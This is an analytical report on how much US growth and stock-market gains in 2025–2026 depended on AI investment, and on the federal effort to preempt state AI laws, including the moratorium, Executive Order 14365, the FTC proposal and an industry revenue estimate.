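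They attribute the gap to imported equipment. Investment in computers rose at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the three quarters, while computer imports rose by 236%, 47% and 24%. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and other companies assemble many of the servers abroad. Server imports nearly doubled from the same nine months of 2024, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. Evercore ISI got a similar result for the first half of the year after subtracting imports, and Goldman Sachs has also pointed out how much of the hardware is foreign. The consultancy EY subtracted trade in intellectual property as well as computer equipment and estimated a contribution of 0.4 percentage points for the first half of 2025, or a quarter of growth.

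Net figures like these may be too low. Carpinelli and her colleagues note that official statistics may record some AI servers as everyday business inputs, which would leave them out of the investment total. The statistics may also miss part of what American designers earn on hardware made abroad. An alternative is to add up what technology industries produce instead of what companies invest. On this measure, computer manufacturing, data processing and computer-systems design contributed about 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or some 40% of growth. But most of those industries' work is ordinary computing, so this figure probably overstates the contribution of AI alone.

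The Bank of Italy economists also expected growth from the sale of AI services. A rack of Nvidia's chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rented for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. If data centres stay full, their annual revenue could soon be about as large as the investment. But only sales to final users add directly to GDP, and the economists had to assume that these made up a large part of the total. Household spending data cast doubt on that assumption. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, a study for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley (2026) cites figures from two American banks which suggest that only 2–3% of households pay for AI tools, usually $20–30 a month. Exports and purchases for research also count as final use, so the revenue may still matter, but it would be rash to assume that it matches the investment.

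### What would have happened without the boom

All of these are accounting estimates. They show where growth appeared, but not how much growth the country would have lost without AI data centres. Furman made this point in the same post. He thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. "In very rough terms", this might have made up for about half of AI's contribution.

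Growth without the boom would then have been about 0.8% a year on Furman's original figures and about 1% on BEA's contributions, which is weak but not a recession. The half is a guess, as Furman said, but the investment data give it some support. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters from the end of 2024, and he thought that technology spending had "effectively cannibalised" it. Bivens saw the same weakness but blamed tariffs, deportations, and worries about interest rates and the independence of the Federal Reserve. If AI spending slowed, some of that investment would return under Knightley's explanation, but most of it would not under Bivens's.

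Combining the two corrections by subtracting imports and then halving the remainder probably goes too far. Furman's estimate of half applied to AI's contribution before subtracting imports, and the offset depends on how much money and power data centres use, regardless of where their servers are made. The offset could therefore be as large as AI's entire contribution net of imports in some quarters and much smaller in others.

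AI investment can also reduce growth. Its contribution to growth depends on the change in spending, so companies have to spend more each year for it to add anything. If they spent a trillion dollars two years running, AI investment would add nothing to growth in the second year, and if they then cut back, it would subtract from growth. Equipment and software were 4.4% of GDP by mid-2025. A 25% fall in that spending would have taken 1.1 points off growth before accounting for the drop in imports, and perhaps half of that afterward.

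### The numbers for 2026

In May 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, wrote that AI had been "75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, traced the figure to BEA's first release for the quarter, in which information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2.0% growth, or 76%. Sacks counted all technology investment as AI, as others had done with Furman's number, and he also included research of every kind, even drug trials. He did not subtract imports either.

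The Federal Reserve economists' method gives less than half as much. By then, BEA had revised first-quarter growth to 2.1%. Software, data centres, power and computers added about 1.18 points before subtracting imports, or 56% of growth, and 0.73 points after subtracting them, or 35%. This was still one of the strongest quarters for AI on any net measure. If the rest of the economy had done better and GDP had grown at 3.4%, the same 0.73 points would have been about a fifth of growth.

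Knightley's estimates run to the second quarter of 2026 and compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out swings like those of early 2025. Technology accounted for 50% of growth when he counted all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, and ignored imports. Excluding equipment unrelated to AI, such as medical instruments and photocopiers, reduced the share to 44%. Also subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors reduced it to 36%. He suspected that even this figure included some ordinary computing, and settled on about a third.

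His import adjustment may be too small. He converted imports into real terms with a price index for electronic components because chip prices had risen steeply. If that index rose faster than the prices BEA uses for investment in computers, he reduced imports by more than investment. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) used BEA's contributions to growth for both investment and imports, and found that technology investment and technology imports were roughly "a wash", except in the second quarter. That would put AI's direct effect close to zero for much of the period. But its import figures include semiconductors, some of which go into cars and household goods, so it may subtract too much.

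Bloomberg Economics estimated in September 2026 that AI spending produced about half of the past year's growth, almost the same as the highest of Knightley's three figures. Barclays put the share at only 25% for roughly the same period, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that the Greek news site Sofokleous10 summarised. The two estimates were made within months of each other, and a difference in how the economists treated imports would be enough to explain the gap.

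| Estimate | Period | Categories | Imports subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, cited by Lichtenberg | first half of 2025 | information-processing equipment, software | no | 92% of growth |
| BEA contributions | first half of 2025 | same as Furman | no | 1.05 points, about 67% |
| Evercore ISI, cited by Carpinelli and colleagues | first half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | no | 70% |
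| Economic Policy Institute | first half of 2025 | equipment, software, research, data centres and power, above the 2007–2019 average | no | 0.35 points, about 22% |
| EY | first half of 2025 | generative-AI investment | yes | 0.4 points, about 25% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first nine months of 2025 | technology equipment, software | yes | 15–20% |
| Soto and colleagues | last quarter of 2025 | software, data centres, power, computers | yes | 0.14 points, about 10% |
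| Sacks, cited by Bove | first quarter of 2026 | equipment, software, research | no | 1.52 points, about 76% |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | software, data centres, power, computers | yes | 0.73 points, about 35% |
| Knightley, broadest | year to second quarter of 2026 | all information-processing equipment, software, data centres | no | 50% |
| Knightley, narrowest | year to second quarter of 2026 | computers, software, data centres | yes | 36% |
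| Barclays, cited by Sofokleous10 | past year, as of late 2026 | AI investment | unclear | 25% |

The percentages for BEA, the Economic Policy Institute, EY and Soto and colleagues come from dividing each contribution by GDP growth in the same period. In the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Patro and Rubinton (2026) concluded that AI-related investment contributed "significantly" to growth in the first nine months of 2025. According to the Richmond Fed, St. Louis Fed researchers count equipment, software, research and data-centre construction, which is close to S&P's list and broader than Furman's.

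A defensible estimate is that AI investment has accounted for about 15% to 35% of US growth since the start of 2025, or between 0.4 and 0.7 of a percentage point a year. The lower end fits 2025 better and the upper end fits the first half of 2026. Some individual quarters fall outside this range, and Econbrowser's comparison, if right, implies a lower share. The estimates of half, three-quarters and 92% all come from calculations that include imported servers, or very probably do. They help measure how much demand the boom creates for equipment makers worldwide, but figures that subtract imports are a better starting point for judging the risk of a US recession, because a slump in AI spending would cut imports along with investment. Furman himself has since cited this as one reason why a halt to data-centre construction need not cause a recession. None of these figures includes extra spending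 by households whose shares have risen in value.

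## How far share prices and household wealth depended on AI

Rising share prices also supported the economy, because households tend to spend more when their savings grow in value. In his Economic Policy Institute overview, Bivens judged that this wealth effect had done more for total spending than building data centres had. He also thought it was more fragile, because many of the companies racing to develop AI would fall behind and investors would sell their shares once they saw which ones.

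Politicians may also notice this kind of dependence sooner. Investment statistics appear weeks late, but a fall in share prices is visible the same day, and voters can see it in their retirement accounts.

### What counts as an AI stock

The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, weights companies by market value. In late 2025 seven technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of it. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, put the share of the ten largest companies at about 40% in June 2026, up from 17% in 2015. *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026) points out that only Japan and India have less concentrated markets. But an index dominated by a bank, a miner and a retailer doesn't depend on a single technology as the American one does.

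Cembalest also produced the most widely quoted estimates of that dependence in his note *The Blob* of 24 September 2025. According to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*, he found that AI-related stocks had accounted for 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its capital spending growth since November 2022. Econofact's fact check *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) traces the first two figures to the same note.

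A company's contribution to an index's return is its starting weight multiplied by its own return, much like a component's contribution to GDP growth. Moneycontrol reports that 29 companies directly involved in AI had risen by 181%, while the part of the index with no link to AI had risen by 25%. If the 29 began with 26% of the index and everything else rose by 25%, they would have contributed 47 percentage points (26% of 181) and the rest 18.5. The AI companies would then account for 72% of the total gain and have grown to 44% of the index. Both results are close to J.P. Morgan's own figures. MacroBusiness' *AI bubble builds* (2025) quotes the bank as putting some 30 AI stocks at 43% of the index's value.

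AI's share of the gain depends heavily on which companies are included in the AI group. If a quarter of the group, by weight, consisted of companies that investors valued mainly for phones or online shopping, moving them to the other group would cut AI's share from 72% to 54%. Such calculations also count Amazon's whole gain as an AI gain, including any part due to its retail business. The AI group may also include companies only because they did well. Vertiv, which makes cooling and power systems, became an obvious AI stock after data centres began buying its products, and its shares rose by more than 1,700%.

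Later estimates used different baskets and reached similar results. Cembalest's June note attributed 65–80% of returns, profits and capital spending to 42 companies. Jim Bianco, a market researcher cited by Barchart, attributed 70% of the rise in the index's value since ChatGPT's launch to 41 direct and indirect beneficiaries of AI, including utilities. Bloomberg's figures, which NDTV published in September 2026, show that 20 companies produced nearly three-quarters of the index's 93% gain, with Nvidia alone responsible for about 16%. Bloomberg's figures are weaker evidence because the 20 companies include some outside the AI trade, and the biggest winners of any period account for much of the gain.

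The dependence became less obvious during 2026. Bianco's basket supplied 7.6 of the 8.9 percentage points the index gained through May. By September, semiconductor shares had fallen 19% from their June peak. Cembalest (2026) reports in *Rear Window* that the S&P 500 was still up about 12% for the year at the end of August, although the hyperscalers had lagged behind it. Earnings growth had also spread to more companies.

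However, he thought that much of this broader growth still came from hyperscalers' spending, which other companies receive as revenue. An unusually large part of the index's earnings also came from increases in the estimated value of Anthropic and OpenAI, in which some hyperscalers own stakes. If investors lowered their valuations of the two developers, those hyperscalers would report lower profits even if their sales stayed the same. A basket of AI stocks can therefore understate the dependence as well as overstate it. All of these figures predate the market fall of 5 November 2026.

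### How a fall in share prices spreads

Workers who own shares mostly hold them in retirement accounts, often through a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In June 2026, someone with $100,000 in such a fund had about $40,000 in ten companies, whatever they thought of AI. If AI stocks made up 43% of the fund and lost half their value while everything else held steady, the worker would lose $21,500. Someone about to retire has less time than a thirty-year-old to wait for prices to recover, and may have to work longer or live on less.

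When a stock-market fall makes people feel poorer, they put off buying cars, eat out less and travel less. Restaurants and other businesses that lose sales may then cut jobs. These businesses may have nothing to do with AI, and many of their employees own no shares.

Tax receipts can fall faster than share prices because governments tax the gain on a share, not its price. An investor who bought a share at $100 and sells it at $180 has a taxable gain of $80. If the price drops by 35% before the sale, to $117, the gain is only $17, or 79% less. Many investors would also wait for a better price and pay no tax on their gains that year. States that rely heavily on high earners, especially California, are the most exposed to such a fall in receipts.

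Falling share prices also make it harder for companies to raise money. This mattered little when hyperscalers could pay for data centres from their profits, but they now borrow heavily. Cembalest estimated that the five largest hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt in 2026 by the end of August, including debt backed by data-centre leases that they guarantee. If nervous lenders charged more, companies would postpone some projects, and investment would fall at the same time as household spending.

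### The wealth effect in numbers

Bivens's example starts from the price-earnings ratio, which is what investors pay for each dollar of companies' yearly earnings. He supposed that it fell from 40 to 30, slightly above its average for 1989–2019. If earnings stayed the same, share prices would fall by a quarter, and households with about $40 trillion in shares would lose $10 trillion. The standard estimate is that each dollar of lost stock wealth reduces spending by about two cents:

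change in yearly spending = 0.02 × change in stock wealth

A loss of $10 trillion would reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thought this would probably not cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy, even if it all happened within a year, but he doubted the economy would be healthy.

Household holdings had grown to $55.1 trillion by the first quarter of 2026, including mutual funds, according to 方 (2026), *惠譽示警AI股市若劇烈修正 恐拖累美國及全球經濟成長*, a Taiwanese report on research by the rating agency Fitch. Annual GDP was $31.22 trillion at about the same time (Fortune, 2026). The table applies Bivens's two cents to these larger holdings for the 35% fall that Fitch examined in September 2026 and for a fall of one half, roughly what the S&P 500 lost after the dot-com boom.

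| | Bivens's example | Fitch's fall | Dot-com fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Household holdings | $40 trillion | $55.1 trillion | $55.1 trillion |
| Loss of wealth | $10 trillion | $19.3 trillion | $27.6 trillion |
| Cut in yearly spending | $200 billion | $386 billion | $551 billion |
| Cut as a share of GDP | 0.65% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The last two columns may be somewhat high, because mutual funds also hold bonds and foreign shares, which would probably fall less. But two cents is only an estimate, and at three cents Fitch's fall would reduce spending by 1.9% of GDP.

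By the same calculation, a 10% gain in a year on $55.1 trillion of holdings would raise spending by $110 billion, or 0.35% of GDP. That equals the contribution Bivens attributed to AI investment in early 2025, although AI would be responsible for only part of the rise in shares. When he added the effects of AI investment and rising share prices for the previous year and rounded up generously, he got close to 1% of GDP. He thought losing both quickly could come close to causing a recession.

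Fitch itself estimates that the crash would make GDP fall by 0.6% in 2027, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. Fitch otherwise expected growth of 2.1%, so the crash would reduce growth by 2.7 percentage points, more than twice the 1.2% that the table gives for the wealth effect at two cents. Several news reports, including one by CNN Chile, say that GDP would shrink by 1.5% in 2027, but that figure is the fall in the second quarter compared with a year earlier.

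Most of the difference comes from Fitch's other assumptions. According to the Tribune's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%*, Fitch also assumed a 15% fall in foreign shares and a "confidence-induced shock to US private capex". Private capital spending falls by more than 6% in the scenario. Business investment is roughly a seventh of the American economy, so such a fall would take 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points off GDP before accounting for imports. The loss is larger compared with Fitch's main forecast, in which investment keeps growing. Weaker economies abroad would also buy fewer American goods. Fitch's estimate of the damage is as low as it is partly because it assumes the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates by 3.25 percentage points in response.

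Fitch did not present any of this as its main forecast, and CNN Chile notes that 35% is about the median fall in past financial crises. The scenario suggests that a large fall in shares would slow the economy considerably, but that a recession becomes likely when companies also cut their investment. A milder scenario from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, reported by Fortune (2025), also combined falling shares with slower technology investment. In that scenario, growth dropped to 0.8% in 2026, which the firm described as "flirting with recession".

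### Comparisons with 2000 and 2008

After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost nearly 80% of its value, but the recession that followed was short. Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, expects that the United States would have a recession like that one if an AI bubble burst.

By some measures, technology shares were also less inflated than in the dot-com bubble. Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial, cited by Fortune (2026), calculated that the Nasdaq-100 had risen by about 140% since ChatGPT's launch, compared with 1,090% between the browser company Netscape's stock-market debut and the peak in March 2000. Technology shares cost about 25 times their expected earnings, against 58 times in 2000. Yet Fitch found that the S&P 500 was almost as expensive relative to average earnings over the past decade as it was in the late 1990s, according to Insider.gr's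 *Fitch*. The two measures differ because profits have risen so quickly. Buchbinder's uses expected profits, and if hyperscalers cut their spending, their suppliers won't earn the profits expected of them.

The 2008 crisis did far more damage than the dot-com crash, partly because so much of the lost wealth was in housing. Each dollar lost on a house reduces spending by at least four cents, and perhaps six, compared with two cents for a dollar lost on shares. Bivens calculated that, relative to the size of the economy, his $10 trillion loss was about half of what households lost in the years around 2008, and that half of the earlier loss was in housing. An equivalent loss today would be $20 trillion, half of it in housing. The housing loss would reduce spending by $400–600 billion and the other losses, at two cents per dollar, by $200 billion, for a total of $600–800 billion. Fitch's fall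 in shares would destroy almost $20 trillion of wealth but reduce spending by only $386 billion, about half to two-thirds as much.

Shares make up about 35% of households' net wealth, up from 26% at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Sofokleous10 summarised. The same percentage fall in share prices would therefore hurt households more today.

Economists disagree about how much a crash would harm the economy, even when they assume similar falls in share prices. Furman thinks that a 30% fall, combined with a complete halt to data-centre construction, would not necessarily cause a recession. Kenneth Rogoff, another Harvard economist, told the Los Angeles Times (*As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty*) that a fall of 30% or more was entirely plausible and could easily lead to recession and "widespread financial distress".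 If households cut spending by two cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a 30% fall would reduce spending by about 1.1% of GDP, which would leave a little growth in an economy expanding at 2%. Furman and Rogoff probably disagree more about how a crash would affect lenders than about how it would affect households.

Bivens saw little danger from lending. In the dot-com boom, companies had raised money mainly by selling shares, so when they failed, shareholders lost money but the losses didn't spread from lender to lender as they did in 2008. He found that companies were paying for most of the AI boom out of profits. His conclusion was reasonable given his data, but hyperscalers have borrowed much more since. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose estimates Sofokleous10 also reports, put potential losses on data-centre loans at about $50 billion if a collapse came now, which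 the financial system could absorb. If borrowing kept growing as expected and the collapse came in about two years, losses could reach $2 trillion. This suggests that the danger from lending may not stay small.

Rogoff also warned that the government would have less room for a rescue than in 2008. Publicly held federal debt is now about 100% of GDP, up from roughly 35% before that crisis. In an ordinary recession, investors buy government bonds for safety, which lowers long-term interest rates and the government's borrowing costs. Rogoff said there was no guarantee that this would happen again, because the debt was on an unsustainable path. Bivens was more hopeful and thought the Federal Reserve could still help by cutting short-term rates, since many homeowners could then refinance their mortgages. But most American mortgages follow long-term rates, so this would help much less if Rogoff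 is right. Fitch's scenario carries a similar risk, because large cuts by the Federal Reserve would do less for companies and home buyers if long-term rates stayed high.

A government that doubts it could rescue the economy has more reason to prevent a crash, which makes the dependence argument more plausible. It also has a reason to slow the boom early, since Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply that the same collapse would cost far more in two years than today. Slowing it now would be politically difficult, because the officials responsible would take the blame for the smaller loss and their successors would benefit from avoiding the larger one.

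### Who owns the shares

More than half of American families own some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but the richest tenth own the great majority of them. Fitch found that the wealth effect supports spending mainly among higher-income households. BusinessToday's *Fitch Global Risk Outlook* (2026) reported that low- and middle-income people were struggling with the rising cost of living.

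If share prices fell 35%, a household with $2 million in shares would lose $700,000 and, if it cut annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spend $14,000 less a year. A household with $20,000 in a retirement account would lose $7,000 and spend $140 less. Two cents is an average, and poorer families may cut back by more for each dollar they lose, but the gap would still be very large. A household without shares would lose nothing at first. It would suffer if someone in the family lost a job because wealthier households cut back, which could take months.

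High share prices also do little to win gratitude from voters who own no shares. Shortly before the November 2026 election, the S&P 500 had nearly doubled since ChatGPT's launch, yet 77% of Americans rated the economy only fair or poor in a Fox News poll cited by the Los Angeles Times. Officials who worry about the electorate as a whole therefore have more to fear from a recession than from a fall in the market alone. But the first complaints after such a fall would come from people with large portfolios, who tend to be older, vote more regularly and give more to campaigns.

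## The federal campaign to block state AI laws

In November 2025 President Trump told Congress that state AI laws were endangering economic growth. Republicans had tried to block those laws that summer, losing 99 to 1, and were about to try again. The executive order, the legislative framework and the draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all came after that second attempt failed. The timing matters for the dependence argument because Trump and his allies had settled on this policy before most people had heard that AI investment was holding up the economy.

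### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, claimed that state regulation would impede the market's growth (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Richards (2025), who works on technology policy for the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the patchwork of state laws "hinders economic prosperity" and that a moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework. Business groups make similar arguments against most regulation, and they could have made these even if AI spending had been small.

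A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern the budget. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet access. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, his first version mentioned the fund only in passing, and he linked the two more closely after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns. The think tank argued that the new text still banned state regulation everywhere and probably put the whole program at risk, not just the $500 million that the bill would add to it. Further criticism led to a compromise moratorium of five years. The last version also tried to exempt state laws on children's online safety, according to *Legal Obstacles to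 Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025).

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### Why nearly every senator voted against it

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) pointed out that even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, credits Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with defeating it. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it.

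Blackburn and fellow Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to protect children from AI chatbots, and the states were doing more about that than Congress. State attorneys general objected too, and more than 260 state legislators called the moratorium "reckless". A senator who voted for it would have taken power from officials at home, many in the same party, and perhaps risked the state's broadband money. Hung (2026), in a law-journal study of the moratorium, connects the dispute to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

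Senators could vote to remove the moratorium without endangering the AI boom, because doing so left existing law unchanged and AI spending had been growing fast under it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what the same senators would do with a rule that investors feared.

The growth in AI capital spending casts doubt on the claim that state laws threaten investment. State legislators introduced even more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), yet the four hyperscalers spent 93% more on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Companies might have spent still more without the state laws, or they might have been counting on Washington to block them. But if the laws had been a serious obstacle, spending would probably not have nearly doubled.

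### The "Growth Engine" and the defence bill

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year and often adds unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the idea the next day on Truth Social, writing that AI investment was "helping to make the U.S. Economy the 'HOTTEST' in the World" but that "overregulation by the States" was threatening to undermine this "Growth Engine". He also complained of "Woke AI" and demanded a single federal standard.

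News reports quote two versions of the post, both of which begin with growth. The Axios version ends with a promise to protect children and prevent censorship. The version in Quinlan's article warns that China "will easily catch us in the AI race" and tells Congress to put the measure in the defence bill.

In this post, Trump comes close to making the dependence argument himself, about seven weeks after Furman estimated that technology investment accounted for 92% of growth. But because the statement was public, it is better evidence of what Trump thought would persuade Republicans than of what worried him.

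Congress left the ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill, even though Republicans controlled both chambers, the growth estimates were well known and the president had cited the boom. Scalise told Politico that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban. Reason predicted that opposition from Blackburn and Hawley would also keep a separate bill below the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the attempt as well. The boom had become a much more prominent argument since July, but the ban still failed because of the same objections about children and states' powers.

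### The reasons in the executive order

On 8 December, after the defence bill had gone ahead without the ban, Trump announced that he would sign an order that week, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes the November post.

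| Reason | Trump's post | Executive order | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and investment | the opening claim | one clause, about investment already secured | the post, quoted, and a mention of "economic prosperity" |
| China and other rivals | in one of the two versions | a race with unnamed "adversaries" | China in the quotation; foreign competitors elsewhere |
| Compliance costs | a "patchwork" of 50 regimes | first objection to state laws | the opening sentence and later points |
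| Ideology in models | "Woke AI" | second objection | the quotation and a separate point |
| Laws that reach beyond a state's borders | absent | third objection | a complaint that strict states "dictate national AI policy" |
| Children | a promise in one of the two versions | a promise and a partial exemption | a promise |

The references to children are there to reassure people like Blackburn, whose concern for children led them to oppose the earlier attempts to block state laws. Protecting children is not really a reason for blocking those laws.

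The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), barely discusses growth. The word occurs once, in a passage about applications that need fast internet connections. Trump cited "trillions of dollars of investments" as an existing achievement of his policies, but he did not claim that state laws might drive that money away. He wrote that the laws threatened "to stymie innovation" and devoted more space to winning a technological race.

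Part of the explanation may be legal. The administration expected to defend the order in court, where a burden on interstate commerce can be grounds for overturning a state law but fear of a recession cannot. A draft that leaked in November shows more of what its writers thought. According to Bullock, they attacked California's frontier safety law by name, dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed such laws on people using fear to shape regulation in their own interest. The final text omitted all of this, and none of the changes Bullock considered significant concerned growth. The draft reads more like the work of officials who doubted the danger than of officials who accepted it but feared investors' reaction.

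The order's exemptions are harder to reconcile with fear of losing investment. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, states' own use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure" (other than general permitting reforms). Data-centre rules can stop construction, as New York's moratorium did seven months later. An administration mainly concerned with protecting AI investment would have started with those rules. It may have decided that overriding local control of land was politically hopeless, but it was willing to lose votes over other state laws.

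### What the order could do to the states

Trump's executive order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, and told two agencies to look for ways to override state laws. An executive order only instructs federal officials. A president cannot cancel a state law, and Trump did not claim that he could. Congress can override state law by statute, and a federal agency sometimes can by regulation if Congress has given it the authority.

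The Justice Department's task force was responsible for the lawsuits. One of its grounds was the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It limits how far a state may obstruct that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws exceed those limits.

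Bullock thought the argument would probably fail against frontier safety laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. Supporters of the argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which also allows courts to strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the law in *Pike* required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the court distinguished it from safety laws. To use *Pike* against a law like New York's, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits are small, a judgement courts usually leave to legislators.

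Other lawyers were sceptical. WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that such suits normally come from parties that can show economic injury, not from the executive branch. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) expected "significant obstacles in court". The task force could also argue that existing federal regulations override a state law, but it had few federal AI regulations to cite.

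The threat to funding looked more effective. Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, to deny states with such laws any money from the BEAD broadband program that was not meant for building networks. That money totaled more than $21 billion nationwide. He also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont's legislature that it was unclear whether the agency that runs the broadband program had the power to withhold the money.

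Even a lawful threat would work badly against the states that matter most for frontier AI. Bullock quotes two critics who argued during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states need broadband money, while California and New York can do without it. Republican states also have political reasons to avoid a quarrel with the White House. Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House objected, fits that pattern.

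The administration used these powers sparingly. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, claiming that laws which "promote ideological bias" threaten "national and economic security". Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. As of mid-June, ABC News had found no sign that the government had withheld money from any state.

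### The March framework and the FTC's proposal

Lasting preemption required Congress to act, so on 20 March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the administration asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration said that a patchwork of state laws would "hinder our national competitiveness".

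The most important recommendation for frontier safety is that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This would rule out most state frontier safety laws. The administration did not propose equivalent federal duties. It wanted national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers, but it told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

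The framework discusses growth mostly in passages about building data centres and training workers. The White House wanted to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure and protect households from higher electricity costs. It again left states free to decide where data centres may go. A White House afraid of losing the boom might well want faster permits, but granting them did not require overriding any safety law.

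Trump had ordered the FTC, which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, to explain how that power might override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July with a proposed policy statement. It argued that a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological purposes may be deceiving customers, so a state law that forces companies to do this would conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted". Its example was Colorado's law, which the state had already replaced. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as carrying out Trump's executive order.

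The theory would hardly affect frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident does not require changing a model's answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the commission that it could not override state laws that Congress had left in place, and that the proposed statement would violate the First Amendment by making officials judge which AI outputs are accurate (EFF 2026). The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast.

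The proposal was about ideology. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, linked it to Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance" in AI. That goal is closer to competing with China than to avoiding a recession.

### The 600 billion dollar estimate

The $600 billion figure was the second estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Meta and Google among others, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's first paper, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published in May during the debate on the moratorium, estimated that the federal government would gain up to $269 billion over ten years. Six months later, while Republicans were trying to use the defence bill to block state AI laws, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) more than doubled that estimate.

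| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption if Congress preempts state laws | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue over ten years | up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

To estimate the saving on contracts, the association assumed in November that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that preemption would raise adoption among federal contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. This also assumes that contractors would pass the whole gain on to the government in lower prices. The association offered no evidence for the 20% figure.

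The tax estimate has a more serious problem, which is that it credits preemption with all of AI's predicted effect on GDP. The association started with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget-research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP, so it would collect an extra $114 billion that year. Smaller amounts for the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion. By crediting all of this to preemption, the association in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if state laws remained.

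The association did not make such an extreme assumption about contracts. If preemption increased the GDP gain by the same 20%, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. The total would then be about $150 billion, a quarter of the published figure, and would still depend on the unsupported 20%.

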